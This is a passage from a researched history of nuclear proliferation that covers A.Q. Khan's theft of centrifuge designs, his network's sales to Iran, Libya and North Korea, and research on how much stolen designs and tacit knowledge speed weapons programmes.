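Khan had a personal interest in saying this, because nobody else in the programme had his contacts. But the purchases support his claim. Butt was already approaching URENCO's suppliers in August 1975, while Khan still worked at FDO. Pakistan later ordered 6,200 steel tubes from a Dutch factory that Khan had visited. Slebos, who first flew to Pakistan in late 1976, said he had delivered "the whole range from electronics to the construction materials", all of it legal to trade. In a foreword to Slijper's report, the physicist Zia Mian thinks perhaps a thousand companies took part in some way.

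The law did little to stop them. A Dutch court convicted Slebos of illegal exports in 1985, but he ended up with only a fine. In 2005, after almost three decades in the business, he was sentenced to a year in prison, with eight months suspended. In Germany, several important prosecutions over exports to Pakistan ended in acquittals or dropped charges, according to PRIF, a German peace research institute.

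American officials began to track Pakistan's purchases in the late 1970s. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that they believed they could delay the programme and make it more expensive, even if they could not stop it. Burr agrees that espionage alone was not enough to give Pakistan the bomb. Pakistan had to keep buying what the programme needed, so other countries could still interfere with it after Khan took the designs.

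### The plant at Kahuta

Bhutto had decided around 1972 that Pakistan should have nuclear weapons. PAEC at first pursued plutonium and tried to buy a plant from France to separate it from used reactor fuel. The United States persuaded France to cancel the sale in 1978, after the French had partly built the plant at Chashma, and PAEC struggled to continue without them. The United States learned of the centrifuge project only weeks after the cancellation.

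On his return Khan joined PAEC's centrifuge project, which the PAEC engineer Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood was running. He soon quarrelled with his superiors. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, independent of PAEC, and he built the enrichment plant at Kahuta. PAEC continued to work on plutonium and the design of the bomb, so Pakistan now had two rival agencies working towards the same weapon.

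| Step | Date | Time since the centrifuge decision |
|---|---|---|
| Munir Khan recommends a centrifuge programme | January 1975 | |
| A.Q. Khan leaves the Netherlands | December 1975 | 11 months |
| Khan's laboratory first enriches uranium | April 1978 | 39 months |
| Pakistan has enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon | Mid-1980s | About 10 years |
| Pakistan tests nuclear weapons | May 1998 | 23 years |

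Khan's laboratory had working prototypes less than two and a half years after he left Amsterdam, but it took about seven more years to produce enough material for one bomb. A working prototype showed that the drawings were good, but not that the machines would run together as a plant. In 1960, Union Carbide had found no sign that anyone had linked even two centrifuges. Pakistan also had to import much of what it needed, one order at a time, while other governments tried to block the orders.

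The last gap in the table, from the mid-1980s to 1998, had little to do with enrichment. Pakistan had good reasons to have a bomb and not to test it. The United States had cut off aid in April 1979 over the plant at Kahuta, but it needed Pakistan as an ally after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and it imposed no serious penalties for years. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May 1998 because India had tested on 11 and 13 May.

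China may also have shortened the wait. News reports claim that it gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium in 1982. If so, Pakistan could have had material for a bomb before Kahuta had produced enough. The evidence that China also supplied a bomb blueprint is stronger, because Libya later handed over weapon plans that were reportedly Chinese, with notes in Chinese in the margins. Laufer identifies the design Khan acquired as that of a bomb China tested in 1966. It would have given Pakistan a design that had already worked, as Fuchs had given the Soviet Union.

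The time Khan's theft saved Pakistan is harder to estimate than the time the spies saved the Soviet Union. The Dutch officials' "considerable" is the nearest thing to an official estimate. Union Carbide had expected a country with very little industry to need eight years and help from an industrial country, but Pakistan took about ten years with stolen designs and European suppliers. Either the forecast was optimistic, or Pakistan made poor use of the designs and suppliers. Other countries have built centrifuges without stolen designs, and Pakistan might eventually have done the same, but in 1974 it had no centrifuge programme for the theft to speed up. The theft probably saved Pakistan more years than spying saved the Soviet Union, because the Soviets had the physicists and factories to build a bomb without stolen information.

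### Khan's share of the credit

Pakistanis came to call Khan the father of their bomb, a title that gives him too much credit and that he did little to discourage. Mian calls him a central figure in the weapons programme, but notes that PAEC's chairman was responsible for it when Khan came home. Laufer credits PAEC with Pakistan's first generation of weapons, and Albright's account gives it a large part in the enrichment work as well. Munir Khan proposed the centrifuge programme, arranged a supply of the uranium gas that centrifuges need and started a team to design a bomb while A.Q. Khan was still in Amsterdam. Butt was doing the buying in Europe. Burr says Pakistan had other sources of information about centrifuges, though he still gives Khan's organisation a central role in producing weapons-grade uranium.

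Khan's claim to credit for giving Pakistan the centrifuge also conflicts with his denial that he took any secrets from the Netherlands. If he had brought home only general information, other metallurgists could have done as much, and his value to Bhutto would have been hard to explain.

But a bomb needs fissile material, and after the French plant was cancelled, PAEC had no prospect of getting plutonium soon. Munir Khan recommended centrifuges only after A.Q. Khan had offered to help. Without that offer, PAEC's bomb designers could have finished their work and had no fissile material to use, unless China had supplied it.

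## 1987 to the present: how the Khan network sold the technology on

In the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory switched to a faster centrifuge, adapted from another URENCO design, and no longer needed many of its older machines. Laufer reports that Khan also began ordering about twice as many parts as Pakistan's own programme required. He could sell the surplus through the dealers who had helped him buy parts, which gave them more business. Western intelligence services were watching his purchases, but at first they seem to have assumed that everything he ordered was for Pakistan.

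Khan had looked for a customer even earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, spent years reconstructing Libya's secret programme. Its report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), describes a January 1984 meeting at which Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official. Libya declined because it lacked trained people. From 1987, Khan's laboratory published papers in technical journals that included information Western countries kept secret. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, suggest that these papers also served as advertising. They think Khan wanted money, but also wanted to help Muslim countries and resented Western controls on nuclear technology.

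### How the network worked

Khan and a few colleagues in Pakistan supplied the designs and the first machines. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman living in Dubai, organised the sales and handled the money. Several other members were European engineers and traders who had long sold to secret nuclear programmes. Investigators had suspected Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, of supplying Pakistan and Iraq before his sons Urs and Marco joined the business. Gotthard Lerch, a German whom Swiss police arrested in 2004, had worked for a company that sold equipment to Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and South Africa. Goods from many countries passed through Dubai, where the network had several companies, on their way to customers.

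The early sales were mostly of machines Pakistan no longer needed. Libya's order came later and required about a million parts, so the network had to have them made. In December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract with Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, for 25,000 parts. Workshops in Turkey and South Africa made other equipment. The IAEA lists 13 countries where the network found manufacturers or shippers for the Libyan order.

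The Malaysian company later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Albright and Hinderstein accept that its owners seemed unaware of the real customer. Groves had kept Manhattan Project workers ignorant to protect a secret, but in Khan's network ignorance allowed ordinary factories to contribute to a weapons programme. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called the network "the Wal-Mart of private-sector proliferation", according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), an article from the British defence institute RUSI.

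### Iran, the first buyer

Khan is thought to have visited Iran in February 1986 and January 1987, and the first sale followed in 1987. Laufer describes a reported plan to help Iran build a plant with 50,000 centrifuges, and a wider package that included help with work needed for a bomb. Reported prices range from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Iran told the IAEA that it had accepted only centrifuge drawings and sample machines and had turned down the weapons part of the offer.

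By Laufer's count, Iran had received more than 2,000 parts and sub-assemblies by 1995. Some had been meant for Libya. The network had bought equipment for a Libyan order in 1991, but the UN imposed an embargo on Libya the next year, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen it there and received some of it.

Another delivery, in 1994 or 1995, included surplus machines from Pakistan. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, Albright and Hinderstein (2006) estimate that Iran received about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s, which could have produced roughly a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium in a year. By 1996 Iran also had drawings of the newer model. Albright and Hinderstein also report that, by Iran's own account, its officials met with the network 13 times between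 1994 and 1999.

Iran therefore got much less than a plant from the network. When IAEA inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they noticed that someone had modified the Dutch design. Iran has since developed at least ten models of its own, according to RUSI. Albright and Hinderstein think that without Khan, Iran probably could not have enriched uranium with centrifuges, because the network let it skip many difficult research steps. RUSI reports that others doubt this, since Iran did much of its own buying abroad and a determined state may not need a supplier like Khan.

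Both views could be right about different periods. The drawings and samples must have saved Iran time in the late 1980s, when it was choosing a design, but they cannot explain the eight or more models that Khan never sold to Iran. Neither side estimates how many years Iran saved.

### North Korea, and the offers that came to nothing

Pakistan and North Korea began to cooperate on missiles in 1992, and Khan's laboratory developed the Ghauri, a missile based on a North Korean one, with North Korean help. Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times. Many officials and researchers believe that he traded centrifuge technology for missile technology, but the terms remain unknown.

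RUSI estimates that the network delivered about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment to North Korea around 2000. Albright and Hinderstein think North Korea also got drawings and a list of suppliers. North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme, but in 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern-looking plant that appeared to have about 2,000 machines running. Two dozen centrifuges would have been useful mainly as examples to copy, and North Korea must have made or bought nearly all of the others. It was already producing plutonium, so Khan gave it a second source of fissile material.

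Iraq passed up a better offer than either country is known to have received. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man claiming to represent Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design, help with enrichment and supplies from Europe. The intelligence officers thought Khan wanted money. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap and advised asking for a sample, which they later said never came. UN inspectors found memos about the offer in 1995 on a farm belonging to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, but Khan and the Pakistani government denied making it. The war over Kuwait began about three months after the offer, so Iraq may have run out of time to pursue it.

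The network also made offers to Egypt and Syria but apparently sold them nothing. Khan traveled to Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, which led to suspicions that he or his associates had offered help to al-Qaeda, though nobody has published proof.

### Libya's ten thousand machines

Libya bought more from the network than any other customer but achieved the least. It had worked on centrifuges since the early 1980s with a foreign expert, who left in 1992 without producing one that worked. Meanwhile, Libyan officials had met Khan again, and in January 1991 the network delivered drawings and some parts. The Libyans felt the delivery was not worth what they had paid.

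The Libyans went back to the network in 1995. In 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older model and parts for another 200. They first got a single machine to pass a test in October 2000, about 40 months after deliveries began. Khan's laboratory had enriched uranium 28 months after he left the Netherlands, and it had not started with assembled machines. The Libyans began to link centrifuges together in three small groups, but had completed none of them by April 2002, when they packed up the equipment and moved it for security reasons.

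Libya had not got its small order working, but it went on to place a much bigger one. In September 2000 it received two centrifuges of the newer model, one of which was not fit to enrich uranium. It ordered 5,000 more, a number it later raised to 10,000, along with the supporting equipment and a workshop to make spare parts. A plant of that size could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002. A year later Libya still could not assemble a complete machine, because the network had not delivered any of the rotating parts.

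In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents for building a bomb. Albright and Hinderstein write that these covered nearly all of the Chinese design that Pakistan had apparently received, and included handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese experts. One note reportedly read "Munir's bomb would be bigger", probably a dig at the head of the rival Pakistani agency. Libya reportedly handed the papers to inspectors in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. Libya said it had never used them, and the IAEA found no sign that it had.

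Albright and Hinderstein estimated in 2005 that Libya could have assembled its plant in four or five years if nobody had intervened. That seems too short. The network had promised technical help, but Libya had needed more than three years to test one machine, and the IAEA concluded that Libya could not produce the uranium gas that centrifuges use or make weapon parts. A South African company in the network had tried to make one of the missing spinning parts and failed. According to RUSI, much of what Libya did receive hardly left its packing crates.

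Libya's program was also an expensive failure. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, recalled that American officials told the Libyans they believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. The Libyans replied that they thought the price was $200 million.

| Country | What the network offered | What it delivered | What the country achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Reportedly a plant of 50,000 centrifuges and help with weapons | Drawings of two models, samples and about 500 machines | At least ten models of its own and a large stock of enriched uranium |
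| Iraq | A bomb design and help with enrichment | Nothing, according to Iraqi officials | Nothing from this offer |
| North Korea | Unknown, probably in exchange for missile technology | About two dozen centrifuges, drawings and a list of suppliers | A plant with about 2,000 machines by 2010 |
| Libya | A complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, a workshop and a bomb design | 22 assembled machines, many parts and the bomb documents | A successful test of one centrifuge, but no enriched uranium |

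Libya paid the network more than Iran did but made less progress, so money evidently does not explain the difference. Iran bought samples and drawings and built its own industry to use them, while Libya tried to buy a complete industry.

### Whether the Pakistani state knew

Khan claimed in 2004 that he had acted without the knowledge of any Pakistani government. General Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup in October 1999, said the same. Musharraf had forced Khan to retire from the laboratory in March 2001, and he admitted that suspicions about nuclear sales had been a critical reason. The forced retirement is evidence that Musharraf wanted to restrain Khan, but it also means that he suspected Khan almost three years before arresting him. During those years Libya received the bomb documents and most of its parts.

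Khan also gave a different account, in which General Jehangir Karamat, head of the army in 1997, knew that Pakistan was exchanging enrichment help for North Korean missile technology. Several reports claim that Karamat secretly visited North Korea in December 1997. Karamat replied that he had never been there and had known nothing about any nuclear sales. In May 2008 Khan told the *Guardian* that his confession "was not of [his] own free will", according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. He was under house arrest when he confessed, so he may have said what the government wanted, but by 2008 he also had good reason to share the blame.

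The circumstantial evidence counts against the Pakistani government. Soldiers worked at Khan's laboratory and travelled with him to North Korea, and defence programmes were exempt from the normal export controls. In 1999 the government published an advertisement explaining how to apply to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Advertising a public procedure does not prove that officials approved secret sales, but it makes it hard to believe that only Khan had thought of selling centrifuges.

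Pakistani officials also changed their story. In January 2004 they denied that any nuclear technology had gone to Libya and said that any transfers to North Korea had stopped before Musharraf took power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. Khan confessed to the Libyan sales the next month, and the government later said the transfers to North Korea had ended in 2001, well into Musharraf's rule. It also claimed that deliveries to Iran had ended in 1991, although Tahir told the Malaysian police about a delivery in the mid-1990s. Pakistan let the IAEA send Khan written questions and gave it some centrifuge parts to analyse, but never let foreign investigators interview him.

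The Pakistani government's knowledge or approval of the sales probably varied by customer. Albright and Hinderstein consider North Korea the most likely case of official involvement, and the missile supports their view, because it went to the Pakistani state and not to Khan. The large Libyan order looks more like private business, since Khan and his partners got the money and most of the parts came from outside Pakistan. Iran is the hardest case to judge. The two governments had good relations at the time of the first sale and reportedly made a secret agreement to train Iranians in Pakistan, but nobody has confirmed what it covered.

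### The seizure and the confession

By 2000 American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network, and in early 2003 the American and British governments decided to shut it down. On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, made an unplanned stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian officials told the captain to unload five containers, which they identified by number. These held thousands of parts from the Malaysian factory, enough for about 1,000 centrifuges by Laufer's count.

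The Americans and the British kept the seizure quiet. They had been negotiating with Libya for some time and could now show its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, how much they knew. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure was only part of the reason, because the talks had begun long before it, but it made denial pointless. It also missed another container of centrifuge parts, which the same ship delivered to Libya in March 2004. Libya reported the delivery to the Americans and warned that more might turn up.

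Pakistan was slower to yield. In early 2004 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, telephoned Musharraf and told him that the United States would soon publish what it knew. "You need to deal with this before you have to deal with it publicly," Powell said. On 4 February Khan confessed on television, in English, and spoke of an "error of judgment". Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards and kept him under house arrest. Khan died in 2021.

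Few of the others received much harsher punishment. Pakistan detained many people but by mid-2006 had prosecuted none of them. Malaysia detained Tahir without announcing any charges. In September 2012 a Swiss court accepted a plea bargain from the Tinners. Urs and Marco received 50 and 41 months, which they had already served while awaiting trial, and their father got a suspended sentence, according to TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

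American intelligence told the Swiss in 2004 that the Tinner family had also worked for the United States and had helped to break up the network. Over the next three years, several senior American officials raised the case with Swiss ministers. In August 2007, the Swiss government refused to let prosecutors pursue the family for spying. This account comes from *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence.

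### Why the agencies waited

The agencies watched Khan for about 25 years before they stopped him, and their reasons for not stopping him sooner changed. In the 1980s they were looking for his purchases and largely missed his sales. By the early 1990s they suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran, and by the late 1990s they had signs that it was helping North Korea too. When American officials complained, Pakistan denied everything. The Americans were unwilling or unable to show enough evidence to change its position, and they did not want to spoil their other business with Pakistan.

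Pakistan had its own reasons to leave Khan alone. He ran the plant that produced the country's fissile material, and his arrest might have disrupted the weapons programme. He was also a national hero and had worked to build that image.

Watching the network brought in more information, while acting too early could have exposed the informants and left suppliers in a dozen countries free to carry on. The Americans had faced much the same problem with the Venona cables and Theodore Hall. The parts on the ship gave the Americans and the British proof they could show to Libya and Pakistan without revealing who had told them about the cargo.

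Waiting did more harm in some years than in others. Iran already had its drawings and machines by 1996, so the most harmful delay came in the early 1990s, when the agencies had suspicions but no known informants. After 2000 they had better information, and waiting while Libya ordered a plant it could not run did little harm. But in those same years the network gave Libya the bomb documents, and American officials could not have been sure that nobody else was getting them.

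### Copies nobody could count

Khan had carried paper drawings out of the Netherlands, but by the end his network kept much of its information on computers, including material on weapon design, which the IAEA called "a matter of serious concern". According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), members could e-mail such files or carry them on a memory stick. Governments could seize centrifuges and seal Libya's paper documents, but they could not know how many copies of a file existed.

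In November 2004 Swiss police seized a large amount of data, much of it encrypted, from the Tinners' homes. In the spring of 2006 IAEA experts found plans for nuclear weapons in the data, in 30 to 40 files totalling about 200 pages. The Swiss justice minister first heard about the plans that July, from his American counterpart in Washington. American officials said that the plans came from Pakistan's own weapons programme and that Khan had had them digitised. In October a Swiss working group realised that the police had left the original data with the Tinners in 2004, and officers had to go back for it.

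These plans were more dangerous than the ones in Libya. Albright (2008) writes in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* that some described smaller, more advanced Pakistani weapons that would have suited Iranian or North Korean missiles. He adds that Pakistani officials were genuinely shocked when the IAEA told them, which is some evidence that the government had not approved this part of Khan's business. HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says* noted that the IAEA would not publicly confirm that a second design existed, but the Swiss parliamentary report leaves little doubt that the files contained weapon plans.

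The United States offered to keep the plans safe and let Swiss prosecutors consult them. On 14 November 2007 the Swiss government instead ordered all the evidence in the case destroyed, including papers that had nothing to do with weapons. A minister later said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep the plans and that terrorists might get hold of them, Swissinfo reported. But the parliamentary committee found no compelling reason in international law to withhold the plans from the courts, and called the destruction disproportionate.

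The destruction was also incomplete. In December 2008 a prosecutor came across 39 binders of copies in his own office's archive, some containing material on building nuclear weapons. The federal police had made the copies in 2006 for convenience, and someone had put them in the archive for lack of space and forgotten them. The Commissions de gestion's *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010), a Swiss parliamentary report, adds that copies held by two courts had also survived. Officials destroyed the binders' sensitive contents only after the Tinners' sentences became final in 2013, except for a few documents they gave to the IAEA.

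So a well-run government that wanted to destroy a set of files in its own buildings missed some of them, and it had no chance of finding copies elsewhere. Investigators reportedly found the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, and a senior IAEA official told Albright that other people were bound to have received it.

American intelligence may have had a copy of the weapon plans since 2003. The Swiss justice minister wrote in 2007 that, according to prosecutors, six American agents had searched the Tinners' home on 21 June 2003 and copied all the electronic data. Albright believes that the Tinners never told the CIA about the plans. These accounts can both be true if the plans were among the copied files but the agents could not read them or did not yet know what they had.

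There is no public evidence that any country has used the digital plans. Whoever has them still needs fissile material, and Libya did nothing with its paper set. But for a country that already has enriched uranium, a design developed by another state's experts would remove much of the remaining work.

### Iran's programme after the strikes

In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that weapons-makers use. A 2015 agreement with foreign powers, now defunct, had limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, although the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme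 until 2003.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. President Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" the programme. Murphy and Götz (2026) report in *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* that they destroyed or badly damaged some of the enrichment plants. Outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of the programme as a result. IAEA inspectors, who had been in Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, left the country at the end of June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with them.

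An agreement that September to let the inspectors return lasted about ten weeks. Iran declared it void on 20 November, according to an IAEA report whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and nuclear sites came under further attack. The worst of the fighting ended in April, but talks on limiting the nuclear programme have not begun. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

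On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it still could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were, or what had happened to another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the United States was offering $20 million for information about the programme. Grossi had said in March that much of the most highly enriched material was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. The IAEA has never seen the plant and does not know exactly where it is.

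None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. The IAEA says only that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted the material. Russia had offered to take the uranium. Iran says it needs it for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, and a senior official has said that none of it will leave the country, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

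Bombing can destroy plants and machines, which the network mostly left Iran to build itself. It has much less effect on what Iran's engineers learned from designing ten centrifuge models over more than three decades. How fast they could rebuild depends on how many machines, workshops and experienced people survived, and nobody outside Iran can count them while inspectors are shut out.

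## 1964 to the present: what research found about copying and reinventing

The designs that Fuchs and Khan stole went to governments that were also paying for factories or foreign parts, so neither theft shows how much a design helps by itself. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, the second American weapons laboratory, studied part of that question by asking a few young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one. Four countries already had the bomb, China was about to become the fifth, and officials in Washington wanted to know how many more could follow.

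### The Nth Country Experiment

The experiment aimed to test whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design using only unclassified technology, according to declassified papers quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). Nautilus reports that there were three physicists, all with recent doctorates, while Amusing Planet's *The 1967 Experiment That Proved Anyone Can Design a Nuclear Weapon* (2023) describes two, Dobson and Selden. Dobson had never heard the names of the bombs the United States dropped on Japan.

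They had a university library, a punch-card computer and their general training. Much of what they read was public because of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. They could not consult classified research, although everything they wrote became classified at once. To test an idea, they described the experiment on paper, and an intermediary took it to weapons designers they never met. An answer came back a few days later, but they could not tell whether anyone had run the experiment or only calculated the result. They also had an advantage over the Manhattan Project because, as Dobson put it, "we knew it could work."

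They handed in their design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. The government sent them to lecture at its agencies and laboratories, but nobody told them whether the design was any good until after the last talk, when a Livermore designer said that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

If two or three beginners could do this part-time, stealing a design would seem to save later programmes very little. The result is weaker evidence about how much Fuchs helped the Soviets, because a library in 1964 held far more than anything they could have read in 1945, when the Smyth Report left out implosion altogether.

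The experiment also stopped at the design. The physicists never had to make any of the parts, explode the bomb or obtain fissile material, which Nautilus considers the real obstacle. Even for the design, Dobson and Selden depended on reliable answers from some of the most experienced weapons scientists in the world. A small country would instead have had to build its own test site, learn to use the instruments and work out which results to trust.

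### Why the drawings were not enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied what happened when people did have to build the bomb. Their 1995 article, a version of which appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on the early history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers and the records of other countries' programmes.

The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected a small project. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought about six people could handle the theory, and the first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 staff, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The basic idea of the bomb was already in place by April 1943, when new recruits heard five lectures on it. Most of the growth came from engineering problems that the physicists had thought would be simple.

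Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new colleague took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Their computer programs had up to a million lines, but the designers still relied on judgement to decide when to believe the results. The United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One tried to write down everything he knew in a secret textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

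Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had something to gain from saying that weapons design requires judgement people can learn only by testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the few designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement either. A stronger objection is that nearly all the witnesses had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a basic bomb may need less judgement.

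Their third kind of evidence is how long each country took. The table uses their dates, several of which are approximate.

| Country | Start of programme | First test or weapon | Years | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No evidence of it |
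| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No evidence of it |
| Israel | About 1957 | About 1968 | 11 | Unknown |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unknown |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unknown |

Even the Soviet Union and Britain, which had a detailed description of the American bomb, took longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He ended up needing several times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the amount of experimental work, though Soviet designers had reasons to play down the help they got. China had little help with design. The Soviet Union broke a promise to give it a sample bomb, and Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons experts who visited them as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

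Pakistan reportedly had a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to reproduce an important part of it. Iraq had plenty of money and bought equipment and software on a large scale from Western companies, but after about 15 years of work it still had no bomb in 1991. Israel set Iraq back by bombing its reactor in 1981, but MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a judgement that Iraq's main weakness was a lack of skilled people.

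Livermore's first tests, in 1953, are a popular example. Dennis, in *The Less Apparent Component*, points out that its scientists could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two bombs fizzled. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new. Every foreign country's first test seems to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against a strong version of their argument.

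The table cannot show how much time a design saves either, because each programme also had to make fissile material and some governments were in more of a hurry than others. Britain, which had people who had worked at Los Alamos, took five years, as did France, which designed its own bomb. The British knowledge may have been worth little, or France, starting eight years later, may have had an easier job.

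### Could the bomb be uninvented?

If building nuclear weapons depends this much on skill, the ability to build them can be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented". The textbooks and drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original learning, and other countries might notice in time to stop them.

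This argument has large qualifications. People would still know that a bomb is possible, which is what made Stalin act in 1945. Engineers could learn some of the skills in nuclear power stations and other industries. A country might also settle for a crude weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that even terrorists could build one if they obtained fissile material, but Edward Teller dismissed the idea. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious assessment, which stressed how much specialised experience the work would need. Mackenzie and Spinardi could not rule out a short cut, and they thought South Africa had to some extent taken one.

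They therefore did not think losing the skill would be enough. Governments would also have to control fissile material and stop wanting the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly writes of "unmaking" the whole weapons complex, including its institutions and the meaning people attach to the bomb.

The end of testing could cause some of this loss by accident. The United States paused its nuclear tests for three years from 1958. A designer who remembered the pause said people had started to believe their own calculations, especially younger people once "the old timers" had left.

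Losing tacit knowledge would delay a new programme but not prevent it. Dennis calls such a shortage a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The length of the delay depends on the technology, and the best evidence on that comes from centrifuges.

### Twenty countries and one machine

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuges in 20 countries. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic machine, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign help or any goods that export controls could stop. Kemp, who had been a science adviser at the State Department, and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

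Accounts of his count differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries got centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA when Khan confessed, says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 did so without outside help. On either count, about two thirds of the countries got centrifuges without a supplier like Khan.

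The teams could be very small. After Zippe had reproduced his Soviet machine in Virginia, the American government paid Union Carbide to develop it further. According to Kemp, as summarised by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people succeeded within 15 months. Kemp estimates that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, compares this estimate with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed about 12,000 people at its peak.

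Officials had reached a similar view long before Kemp. Union Carbide reported in 1960 that a small secret plant would in general "not be too difficult" to build. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes the report's publication half a century later.

Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was a barrier until the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary engineering caught up with what a centrifuge needs. The remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research programme, which he thinks held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He concludes that export controls cannot prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and that governments should address the reasons states want them. Jenkins adds that Kemp would keep the controls, because they force a country to develop its own centrifuge, spend time fixing its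 faults and probably settle for a less efficient one.

"Nearly all states" may be too strong. Countries that never tried, perhaps because they knew they would fail, left no centrifuge programme for Kemp to study. MIT News names Italy and Sweden among the countries that succeeded alone, and both had good engineers and plenty of industry. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea, the countries that worried other governments most, all used stolen designs or bought from someone who had them.

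### When a copy takes longer than an invention

MacKenzie and Spinardi found that governments with a description of the bomb still needed years and thousands of people. Kemp found that a dozen or so engineers could develop a centrifuge without stolen drawings. These findings seem to conflict partly because they cover different amounts of work. The programmes in the table ran until a bomb was ready, but a centrifuge is only one machine in one part of such a programme. Pakistan had working centrifuges years before it had enough uranium for a weapon.

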